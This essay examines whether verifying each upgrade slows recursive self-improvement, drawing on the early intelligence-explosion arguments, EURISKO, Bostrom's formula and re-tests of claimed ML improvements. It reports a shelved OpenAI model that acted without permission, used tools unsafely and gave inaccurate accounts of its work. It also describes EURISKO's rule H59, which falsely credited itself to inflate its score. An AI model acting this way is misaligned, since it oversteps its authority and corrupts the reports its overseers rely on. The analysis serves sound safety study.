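# Does the need to check each upgrade slow recursive self-improvement?

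## What it means for a self-improving AI to get an upgrade wrong

Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems help produce more capable AI systems, which then help produce even more capable ones. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once this loop drives most of the progress. People who expect a fast takeoff think AI could go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less, while those who expect a slow one think it would take years or decades.

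Two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for improvement that runs without humans. The broad sense best suits a study of checking because it leaves open whether the loop accelerates. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the narrower case in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute.

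In the wide sense, the self-improvement loop is already running. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed eleven weeks of work inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at about 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), with human researchers still in control. METR's best guess, which Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

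A speed-up of this size may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that, for it to do so, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual gain per point has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, and think it has been rising. In *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) accepts that self-improvement is real but denies that it leads to a fast takeoff.

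### One turn of the loop

Each turn of the loop has three steps. First, a person or an AI system proposes an upgrade, which is any change to a system's code, weights, training procedure or tools meant to make it more capable. The second step is checking, which means finding out by proof or by test whether the upgrade works. Third, the developer or the system itself adopts or discards the change, and the next proposal starts from the result. Generation time is the time it takes to get from one system to a working successor, including checking.

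Upgrades differ in how deeply they change an AI system. The shallowest change its prompts and tools. A language model often runs inside a program that builds the prompt, gets a candidate answer from the model, checks it against tests and decides whether to try again. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) calls this program a controller. A developer can rewrite the controller, or give the model a better file of notes, without changing the model itself. Other upgrades alter the code that trains or runs the model, or its weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A change to the training procedure (the data, the architecture, the rule for adjusting weights) goes deeper, because its effect shows only after someone trains a model with it. A successor model usually combines many such changes in one training run, which makes it hard to tell which of them helped.

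OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it released in November 2026, include small versions of several of these upgrades. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter commentary by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of the tests. In one, the model must write a kernel, a small program that performs a calculation on a chip, that runs faster than a reference version and produces the same output. Another asks it to cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set level of accuracy, and another to improve an already-trained model on a given task within a fixed budget of time and compute. Checking a kernel takes little work, since its output and running time can be compared with the reference version's, but checking a training method requires training a model.

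A test also measures performance only on the cases it includes. Developers therefore keep a held-out set of test items, which they don't use in development, to measure performance on new cases. They still have to choose what to measure. By Sunehag's criterion, an AI improves itself recursively only if its successors can make comparable further improvements with less work. A change that raises an AI's chess rating or biology score may satisfy users without helping the AI make its next improvement.

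### Competence risk and goal risk

Competence risk is the chance that an upgrade leaves the system less capable, or no more capable, than before. Suppose that an AI research agent proposes a new rule for shrinking the adjustments that training makes to the weights. Small trials look promising, so engineers train the next model with the rule. That model answers 7,800 of 10,000 held-out questions correctly, while its predecessor answered 8,100. The system's goals are the same as before, but it is worse at achieving them. The upgrade would still have failed if the score had stayed at 8,100, because the developer would have paid for a training run and gained nothing. An upgrade can also raise the average score while making the system worse at some tasks. Programmers use the term "regression" for a change that breaks something that used to work.

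Goal risk is the chance that an upgrade changes what the system pursues, whatever it does to capability. A recent case shows that a competent model can still have this problem. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. In internal tests the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done.

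The upgrade had worked by the ordinary measure of capability. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks and less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is finished. Jain described a trade-off, also covered in Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in which a model that pushes through obstacles is more likely to push through the ones its users put there on purpose. This failure belongs with goal risk because it concerned what the model did with its ability, and the model would still have passed an accuracy test.

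OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after it dropped the earlier version, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The delay was real, but it is not evidence that competence is slow to check. Much public worry about verification in self-improvement is also not about competence. Rodriguez, for instance, warns that each round of self-improvement leaves less time to verify that a new model is safe before it helps build the next one.

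In practice the two risks overlap. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, in the passages thezvi quotes, lists misleading accounts of experiments among the ways a model could corrupt later research. It also notes that the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A research assistant that leaves out obstacles makes it harder to learn whether its upgrades work. But even a system with fixed aims and perfect candour could be wrong about whether a change had made it better.

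The mistake can be a false acceptance, which means adopting an upgrade that does not improve the system, or a false rejection, which means discarding one that would have improved it. A developer who demands stronger evidence from the same test will make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections. Reducing both requires a better test. The number of bad upgrades accepted also depends on the base rate, the share of proposed upgrades that are real improvements. When good proposals are rare, even a fairly accurate test passes many bad ones for each good one. A false rejection leaves the system as good as it was, and somebody may propose the idea again, but a false acceptance puts a fault in the system that makes or tests the next proposal.

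### The brake argument and the cheap-testing view

The brake argument is the claim that checking costs substantially slow recursive self-improvement. It has five premises.

1. Many proposed upgrades are not improvements. A plausible idea about a complicated system is often wrong, whoever proposes it.
2. Telling which upgrades are improvements takes costly evidence. Small gains are hard to distinguish from chance, and some changes show their effect only after a long training run.
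3. Accepted errors accumulate. A bad change stays in the system, and later changes build on it.
4. Checking gets harder as the system improves. A stronger system needs harder test items, which somebody has to write and be able to grade, and a system with more parts has more ways for a change in one to disturb another.
5. Checking cannot be sped up as fast as the rest of the loop. If AI makes proposals ten times faster to produce, while a training run still takes weeks and a human reviewer reads no faster than before, then the checks set the pace.

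The premises depend on one another. If evidence takes a lot of resources to gather, a developer could skip the checks and adopt whatever looks good, but that is a bad plan because errors accumulate. On the resources required, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and 90% into experiments. Not all of that 90% went to checking, because researchers also run experiments to find ideas. On the supply of proposals, Sunehag reports that the code-hosting site GitHub counted 7.38 billion commits (saved changes to code) in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Sunehag adds that human direction, testing and review help determine which results developers keep. The count doesn't show whether review kept up with the increase in commits.

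The opposing cheap-testing view holds that checking upgrades costs little compared with what they gain. Computers run most tests without supervision, and a developer with enough machines can test a hundred candidates in the time it takes to test one. Mistakes are reversible because the developer has kept the previous code and weights. The developer also pays for a test once but benefits from a good upgrade every time the system runs, including when it works on the next upgrade. Suppose that only one proposal in fifty is good, and that testing a proposal costs a thousandth of what a good one is worth. Testing all fifty then costs a twentieth of the gain. The developer can therefore tolerate a low base rate of good proposals and an occasional false acceptance, provided that the gains outweigh the losses.

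On this view, checking speeds up along with everything else, because a system that can write code can also write tests for it. One evaluation that thezvi describes gives the model the code and logs of failed OpenAI research experiments and has it identify the cause, which is a form of checking. Defenders of this view can also cite METR, which saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks at Anthropic that would prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express. But the doubling that METR found concerns "well-specified tasks", a phrase that Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes from the assessment, and success is easiest to score on those tasks.

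How much testing slows progress therefore depends largely on which upgrades matter. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give a bigger boost where upgrades take few resources to verify, as in making a finished model run more efficiently, than where they take many, as in designing architectures. They also consider a loop that speeds up only one kind of work. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute needed for the easily tested one almost to zero, the total falls by about half, and progress then stalls until AI helps with the other process too. The result is a "growth spurt". Someone who argues that testing takes few resources has to hold that this is true of most important upgrades, or that the others will become easier to test. The METR researchers count experiments among several possible bottlenecks, but they do not find overwhelming evidence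 for any of them and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

### Three things a brake could do

People who agree that checking slows the loop may mean different things. Some may mean that it delays progress. If a developer spends four months building tests before letting AI systems propose upgrades, the AI reaches every later milestone four months late but then grows as fast as it would have without the delay. Others may mean that checking lowers the growth rate. If checks double the time that every improvement takes, progress from any given level of capability runs at half speed, and the system falls further and further behind where it would have been.

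Checking might also end the acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for this. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Let *E* be the percentage by which the pace of improvement in *A* rises when *A* rises by 1%, with outside inputs held fixed. If *E* is above 1, the percentage growth rate of *A* rises as *A* grows, and the acceleration sustains itself. If *E* equals 1, growth is exponential. If *E* is below 1, the growth rate falls, though *A* keeps rising.

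Suppose that *E* would be 1.2 if checks took no time or resources. If checks halve the pace at every level of *A*, *E* stays at 1.2, so the loop runs slower but still accelerates. If instead each 1% rise in *A* brings extra checking that cuts the pace by 0.3%, *E* drops to 0.9 and the loop stops accelerating. Demanding checks are enough to delay progress or lower its growth rate, but they end the acceleration only if the burden of checking grows relative to the rest of the loop. This can happen because checking gets harder as the system improves or because it speeds up less than the rest of the loop.

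## How the early intelligence-explosion arguments treated testing

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better machines, and Good concludes that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. At this step he does not mention failed designs or how anyone would find out that a new machine is better than the last.

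Someone has to build and test each design before the new machine can take over the designing. Suppose this takes six months and one design in four is a real improvement. If the attempts follow one another, a generation takes two years on average, and that doesn't change unless later machines produce a larger share of good designs or need less time to try each one. Capability could still grow exponentially at that pace if every generation were better by the same percentage, but the time between generations would not shrink.

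Good's definition partly answers this objection. Designing tests for a machine is an intellectual activity too, so an ultraintelligent machine would choose better experiments than a human would and learn more from each result. But the physical parts of a test, such as manufacturing a trial chip or running a long computation, take time that clever planning can reduce but not remove. Later readers of Good raised the objection and gave this answer.

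### EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

The first well-documented attempt to build something like Good's loop was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976. His earlier program, AM, used a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, to look for new concepts in mathematics. It began well but became less productive. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attributed this to AM's inability to find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up. Lenat therefore designed EURISKO to apply its heuristics to the heuristics themselves.

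In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) reports that changes to heuristics at first almost always produced rules that were useless, and often worse than useless. Each heuristic was two large blocks of code, a condition and an action, and some blocks were longer than a page. An arbitrary edit to a page of code usually breaks it. Over several years Lenat split the blocks into small labelled parts, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and a high percentage of the edits then gave usable rules. The share of changes that were real improvements therefore depended heavily on how he had written the system.

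Still, only a minority of EURISKO's proposals were good. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting. People later confirmed that rating, and 11 of the 200 were valuable new heuristics. In the design of three-dimensional computer chips, about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting.

EURISKO judged each item by a score called Worth, from 0 to 1,000, which rose or fell with the item's record. Its best-known tests took place in a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players design fleets of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. The program simulated a battle between two fleets, which took between 2 and 30 minutes, and then proposed several rules that could each explain the result. It compared these rules with records of past battles. If more than one fit the records, it designed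 new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and simulated battles between them. After about 1,300 hours of computing, its fleets had won the national tournament in 1981 and, under changed rules, again in 1982.

EURISKO's win seems to be only partial evidence that testing takes little time and effort. A fast simulator let the program try huge numbers of designs without a human opponent, but Lenat also went through the output every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%. He also points out that EURISKO could learn only about the game from the simulator. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board to make the first hit harmless. This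 trick helped in tournaments but would be useless to a real navy.

### The defective rules and how they came to light

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO made, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues could not see what was so good about it, so they watched it run. Whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, though it had contributed nothing. This was an awkward false acceptance because H59 had altered the record that EURISKO used to judge rules. People noticed H59 because its score was so high, and a rule that added its name less often might have survived much longer.

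This kind of fault was hard to repair because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could alter any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually put a small amount of code where the rest of the system could not change it. A system protected this way is not fully self-improving, since it cannot improve the part that judges its improvements.

EURISKO caught some bad rules without help. It once generalised a heuristic, H12, by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version registered as possibly relevant much more often but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, such as a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these rules would also be wrong or too extreme, so EURISKO followed each only some of the time and recorded the results. The ban and a variant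 of one other rule became permanent. A defender of recursive self-improvement would hope to see a program learn general lessons from a failed upgrade in this way.

In another case, EURISKO produced a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. By luck, this heuristic was one of the first that EURISKO eliminated.

EURISKO did worst at modifying the parts of itself that mattered most for self-improvement. Lenat let it modify its main control loop in order to improve it, and he reports that this "always resulted in bugs". He blamed the program's poor knowledge of programming and of how learning works. EURISKO also edited other parts of its code by swapping two equality tests, one faster and stricter than the other. Most swaps in one direction were useless and most in the other introduced bugs, though a few improved the code. Lenat compared a large program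 to a structure in unstable equilibrium, in which a random change is more likely to cause an error than to produce something new and useful.

Lenat estimates that testing a heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because running the heuristic might mean making and testing a dozen concepts. By the same reasoning, a heuristic for making heuristics would take even more effort to test, because judging it means testing the heuristics it produces. This supports the argument that testing slows recursive self-improvement, since the upgrades that do most to speed up later upgrades may be the ones whose value is hardest to measure.

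### Why EURISKO stalled

EURISKO ran for several thousand hours in half a dozen fields without setting off a chain of ever better discoveries. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum write that they had expected computing time to limit the program. They came to blame how little knowledge it started with, and compared the program to a campfire that dies because it is too far from the nearest trees. They argue that a learner without much background knowledge finds it difficult or time-consuming to work out whether each new generalisation will be useful.

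That is partly an argument about checking, because someone who knows a lot about ships can reject most bad designs at a glance and save the slow trials for the rest. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) adds that most learning happens at the edge of what the learner already knows, and that the largest learning programs knew a tiny fraction of what a six-year-old knows. By then he was working on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system could learn mostly by itself. He expected it to reach that point around the end of 1994. If EURISKO was held back by a lack of knowledge, as Lenat thought, a modern language model is much better placed, because it has learned a great deal of common-sense knowledge before it proposes its first upgrade.

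The diagnosis is uncertain. Lenat's main explanation in 1983 was the match between the program's edits and the form in which it stored its rules, but four years later it was missing knowledge. The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies of why it succeeded and why it failed. There is similar doubt about its successor, EURISKO. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that nobody had ever reproduced the program and asked whether it might be a case of Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's cues. Lenat's daily pruning makes that a fair question. His papers give good evidence that a self-modifying program can accept the kinds of bad rule he describes, but weaker evidence about what finally stopped the program.

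### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

EURISKO came up again in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. He argued that it failed to take off because it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets a person skip most of a search. Hanson, in a post called "I Heart CYC", sided with Lenat and argued that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

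The disagreement bears on how much checking would slow self-improvement, although neither man presented it that way. If a system lacks insight, a better design could very quickly raise the share of its proposals that work, and it would waste few tests. If it lacks a mass of detailed knowledge, it has to collect that knowledge first, much of it by trying things.

Yudkowsky's main argument was about recursion. In his post "Recursive Self-Improvement" he imagines asking an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. The AI itself uses X, so it can install any better algorithm it finds and work on the next problem with a better memory. He compares a constant investment, whose total return grows linearly (*y* = *mt*), with one whose returns are reinvested, which grows exponentially (d*y*/d*t* = *my*). In "Hard Takeoff" he concludes that such a loop should either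 run out of improvements or grow explosively. He thought gradual growth was unlikely because it would need just the right rate of diminishing returns.

The AI has to check a new algorithm after writing it and before installing it. Yudkowsky's example is conditional on the AI being able to improve on its existing memory algorithm, so it treats the difficult question of whether the new one is better as settled before the recursion starts. Speed and accuracy are easy to check, because the AI can store a million items under both algorithms and compare the results. It is harder to test whether the new algorithm recalls the right half-forgotten fact in the middle of a long research project, and the next round of self-improvement depends on that kind of recall.

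In "That Alien Message", a post from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky argued that human scientists extract only a little of what their observations could tell them, and that a far better reasoner could work out basic physics from a few frames of video. This suggests that a stronger system would reject many bad upgrades by reasoning alone, and could design tests that separate good upgrades from bad ones more sharply. But it could not get more information from a test than the test contains. If two versions differ by one correct answer in a thousand, no reasoner can reliably tell which is better from their scores on a hundred questions, unless it has other evidence.

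Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In "Fund UberTool?" he imagines a company that claims to have found a set of tools so good at improving one another that it will outgrow the world economy. He thinks an investor would be sceptical, because tools usually improve through many innovations that are made in many places and spread between firms. To do without the rest of the world, an AI project would have to make most of those innovations itself.

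Hanson was mainly concerned with where growth comes from, but a reader can turn his view into an argument about testing. Suppose a system could gain 10% either from one big insight or from a hundred small changes worth 0.1% each. The big insight needs one trial. The small changes need a hundred, and the effect to be detected in each is a hundred times smaller. Many of the small changes may also need to be tried in real use before anyone can tell whether they help, as when a shop tries a new way of stocking shelves for a season. An economy runs millions of such trials at once because its firms are trying things anyway, and their customers' spending in effect funds the tests. A single project has to run the trials itself or wait for others to do so.

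Yudkowsky's side could reply that one project can run the hundred trials at once on copies of its software. Whether that is enough depends on the changes being tested. Copies help when the test is a batch of programming problems, but much less when it is a season of use in a shop or when each copy needs its own large training run.

### If people can tell a bug from an improvement

The most direct defence of self-checking came from a commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*. The commenter argued that intelligence is not magic, so if people have any way to tell whether a change to an AI is a bug or an improvement, an AI can run an algorithm to do the same.

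Another commenter objected that people rely on tests as well as thought to make this judgement. Testing a self-improving system is peculiarly difficult because the main thing to find out about version *N* + 1 is whether it can create a good version *N* + 2. Finding that out means testing version *N* + 2, whose main job is to create version *N* + 3, and so on without end.

The defender answered that abilities correlate, so nobody has to follow the chain. Version *N* can give its successor programming tasks that version *N* finds difficult but whose solutions it can verify. If the successor solves them, it is probably also better at programming itself. Version *N* can also ask for checkable insights into puzzles that it has failed to solve. Another commenter compared the problem to ordinary prediction. Someone who has seen a thing work fifteen times builds a model of why it works, and can then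 use that model to predict what will happen in untried cases.

The defender has the stronger argument on whether a machine can check its own upgrades, since human engineers also improve their tools without an infinite chain of tests. But the argument shows only that an AI could do the checking that people do, not how long the checking would take. If people can recognise an improvement only by training a model for three months and measuring it, an AI can follow the same procedure but will also need about three months. For some upgrades, a proof could replace the trial. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program, uses no trials and rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

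The answer about correlated abilities also depends on the correlation holding when a system searches for high scores. In EURISKO, the heuristic H59 had one of the best scores but no ability behind it. Similarly, skill at short, checkable tasks may go along with skill at research in most systems, but not in the system that did best on the short tasks.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky returned to the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asked about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability a system gains by using the ability it has to improve itself. During the 2008 debate he had compared the process to a nuclear pile. The reaction in a pile grows if each fission causes, on average, slightly more than one further fission, and dies out if it causes slightly less than one. Self-improvement likewise continues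 only if each improvement leads to enough further improvements.

Checking can lower the number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. Suppose each improvement allows the system to find, on average, 1.5 more of the same size. If its tests are so strict that they reject half of the good ideas, each improvement leads to only 0.75 others that the system adopts, and the process dies out unless someone outside the system keeps supplying improvements. Rejecting a good idea does not damage the existing system, but enough such rejections can stop self-improvement. Yudkowsky does not give this calculation, but it is compatible with his framework.

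Much of his evidence comes from historical rates of progress, which already partly include the time spent on testing. He points to human evolution, in which brains grew several times larger over a few million years without clear signs that further growth had stopped bringing benefits. Natural selection tests every mutation, since carriers of a harmful one leave fewer descendants on average, so the pace of human evolution already reflects the time this testing took. The same is true of his example of computer chips, which manufacturers tested before selling them.

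This strengthens the evidence in one way, because it shows that processes that test nearly everything can still make large gains. It also makes the evidence harder to apply to AI. If an AI proposes changes a million times faster than evolution did, its rate of improvement will rise by that factor only if its tests speed up as much. In "Sustained Strong Recursion", another post from 2008, Yudkowsky imagines chip engineers whose minds run on the chips they design, so they think twice as fast with each doubling of chip speed. However, a factory that needs three months to produce a trial chip would still need three months.

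### Where testing fits in Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort a given gain in intelligence takes. As the system improves, it may supply more of the effort itself. If recalcitrance does not rise too steeply, the system then improves faster and faster.

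The formula has no term for testing, so a reader who wants to include it must choose where to put it. Testing can reduce the numerator, because effort spent on tests is not available for design, or increase the denominator, because a gain that needs testing takes more effort to achieve. The two choices are equivalent when nothing else changes, but they give different results when improvements get easier to design as the system grows.

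Suppose, for example, that a system of intelligence *I* supplies all the optimisation power itself, so that this power equals *I*, and that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Without checking, intelligence then grows at the rate *I*². If checking always takes half of the system's effort, the rate is *I*²/2. If instead each unit of improvement needs 0.1 units of checking effort, however easy it was to design, the rate is *I*/(1/*I* + 0.1).

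| Intelligence *I* | Rate without checking | Rate if checking takes half of all effort | Rate if checking adds 0.1 to recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 909 |

If checking takes a constant share of effort, it halves the rate at every level. In the equation, intelligence still becomes infinite in a finite time, but takes twice as long. If checking instead takes a fixed amount of effort, it slows progress less at first, when design takes most of the effort. Later, design takes almost no effort and checking makes up nearly all of the recalcitrance, so the rate approaches 10 × *I*. That is ordinary exponential growth, in which intelligence never becomes infinite in a finite time.

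Someone who thinks testing takes little effort can object to the fixed 0.1, because a more intelligent system might also find easier ways to check. If the checking effort per unit of improvement fell as fast as the design effort, growth would again be explosive. The two sides would then disagree about whether a system gets better at checking as quickly as at design. EURISKO is a small piece of evidence that it may not, since its tests of heuristics took so much more effort than its tests of ordinary concepts.

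Some tests also take calendar time that more effort cannot shorten, and Bostrom's formula, which divides optimisation power by recalcitrance, does not naturally account for this delay. Suppose that each unit of improvement needs a one-month trial, and that each trial can start only when the last has finished. Intelligence then rises by at most one unit a month, whatever the optimisation power. The formula gives this result only if recalcitrance rises in proportion to optimisation power. The system could escape the limit by testing many upgrades in one trial, but the trial would not show which ones had helped.

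## How often claimed improvements turn out to be real

The argument that checking upgrades slows recursive self-improvement assumes that many proposed upgrades are not improvements. Experiment logs test this directly by showing what share of the ideas tried by people or AI systems raised a score. Re-tests of published claims show how often reported improvements hold up. Published improvements should hold up more often than untested ideas work, because the inventors have already discarded the ideas that plainly failed.

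A published gain can fail in three ways. It may vanish when researchers tune the existing method as carefully as the new one. It may not carry over to another computer, dataset or type of model. Or it may shrink as models get larger, which matters because developers try most ideas on small models first.

These failures affect even measurements of speed, which is one of the easiest things to measure. *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of AI agents that tune the software for running language models, reports a kernel that ran 10.6 times as fast as a naive starting version but only 2.03 times as fast as a fair baseline. A speed-up claimed by the company Sakana AI fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times when the same code was compared more fairly. Another upgrade made a task 17% faster on one machine but only 0.5% faster on another of the same hardware model.

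An unfair comparison can also be hard to notice. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers built two versions of a model from the same random seed, so that their shared parts would start with the same weights. But the two programs used random numbers in a different order, so 53 of the 140 shared blocks of weights started with different values. The researchers estimated how much the change in architecture altered the benefit of one way of preparing the data. When they copied the starting weights from one version to the other, the estimate changed from −0.69 to +0.07, with an interval that included zero.

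### Re-tests before 2025

In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2017), Melis, Dyer and Blunsom re-tested the LSTM, a network design from the 1990s, and two newer designs with better published results, one of them found by an automated search. They used a program to look for good settings for all three, and the LSTM performed best. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 58.3 on a standard collection of newspaper text, compared with published figures of 62.4 and 65.4 for the newer designs. Much of the apparent progress had come from comparing new designs with a poorly tuned old one.

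In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues found much the same for GANs, which learn to generate images that a second network can't tell from real ones. They compared seven versions on four sets of images, trying 100 random combinations of settings for each. With enough tuning and restarts, most versions reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a version from the original 2014 paper.

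Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) gave every method the same network and tuning effort, and found that the gains over time were marginal at best. Earlier papers had often claimed more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods, but some had compared methods running on different networks, or had used the test items to decide when to stop training.

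For the 2021 paper *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues rebuilt many proposed changes to the Transformer, the architecture behind current language models, in one shared codebase to see whether their gains carried over. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve performance. Most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. The researchers kept most settings fixed, so they may have underestimated changes that need their own tuning.

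These studies don't give a base rate, because the researchers picked well-known claims rather than a random sample. But they do show that whole fields spent years accepting gains that disappeared in a fair test.

### Faster training rules

The best record since then is for optimisers, the rules that adjust a model's weights during training. Most developers of language models use one called AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten newer optimisers, and the inventors of nine of them claimed to train models at least twice as fast. A 2021 re-test by Schmidt and colleagues had already found that unequal tuning could account for most of the speed-ups claimed at that time.

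Wen and colleagues compared ten other optimisers with AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. On the smaller models, they tuned every optimiser, including AdamW, by varying one setting at a time, keeping any value that clearly reduced the error, and repeating until no change helped. Several earlier papers had taken their AdamW baseline from the published recipe for GPT-3. Tuning only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could have appeared to double the speed of training without being any better than AdamW.

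No alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as the well-tuned AdamW. The advantage shrank as models got larger, to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size it no longer showed up in benchmark scores, which averaged 67.15 for models trained with AdamW and 66.98 for models trained with Muon, one of the strongest alternatives. The fitted trend suggests that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is an extrapolation to a model almost six times larger than any in the study.

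Some of the causes were subtle. The inventors of Sophia, an optimiser with a claimed twofold speed-up, had tuned the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which changed AdamW's best learning rate. Wen and colleagues found no significant advantage for Sophia on models below half a billion parameters. They also saw the ranking of optimisers change late in training, so a developer who stops trials early to save compute may pick the wrong optimiser.

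Most of these claims seem to have exaggerated real improvements. Several alternatives did beat AdamW on small models, and the developers of Kimi K2, a large language model, trained it with a variant of Muon. The re-testers also disagree with each other. Semenov and colleagues, who ran a similar comparison the same year, ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues think this is largely because Semenov's team processed less data in each training step.

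Newer studies of optimisers find that some gains carry over and others don't. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports two refinements to Muon that each helped a standard Transformer with a billion parameters, and helped slightly more together. On a different architecture, each still helped, but the gains no longer combined. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), which used financial data, found that many differences between optimisers were too small to distinguish from chance, even after separate tuning. There may be no general answer to whether one optimiser is better than another, and a system that changes its own architecture might have to test its optimisers again.

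### Where the large gains came from

If so many improvements are small or doubtful, how did AI progress so quickly? By an earlier estimate, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which innovations were responsible.

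One study changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, predicted a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold reduction. A developer who tested each upgrade separately could therefore be right to approve every one and still overestimate their combined benefit almost threefold.

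The Transformer's lead over the LSTM, however, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to 2023 levels of compute and account for a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data contributes 3.7. Those two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where factors that multiply can be added. The largest model they trained had only 29 million parameters, so the exact share is uncertain.

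The change in balance was partly a correction of an earlier mistake. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger models and less into extra data. Later work traced this advice to flaws in their experiments, including the small size of the models. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing model size and data in equal proportion. It isn't clear how many developers had followed the 2020 advice. Those who did had made a false acceptance, which did little harm to small models and more to large ones.

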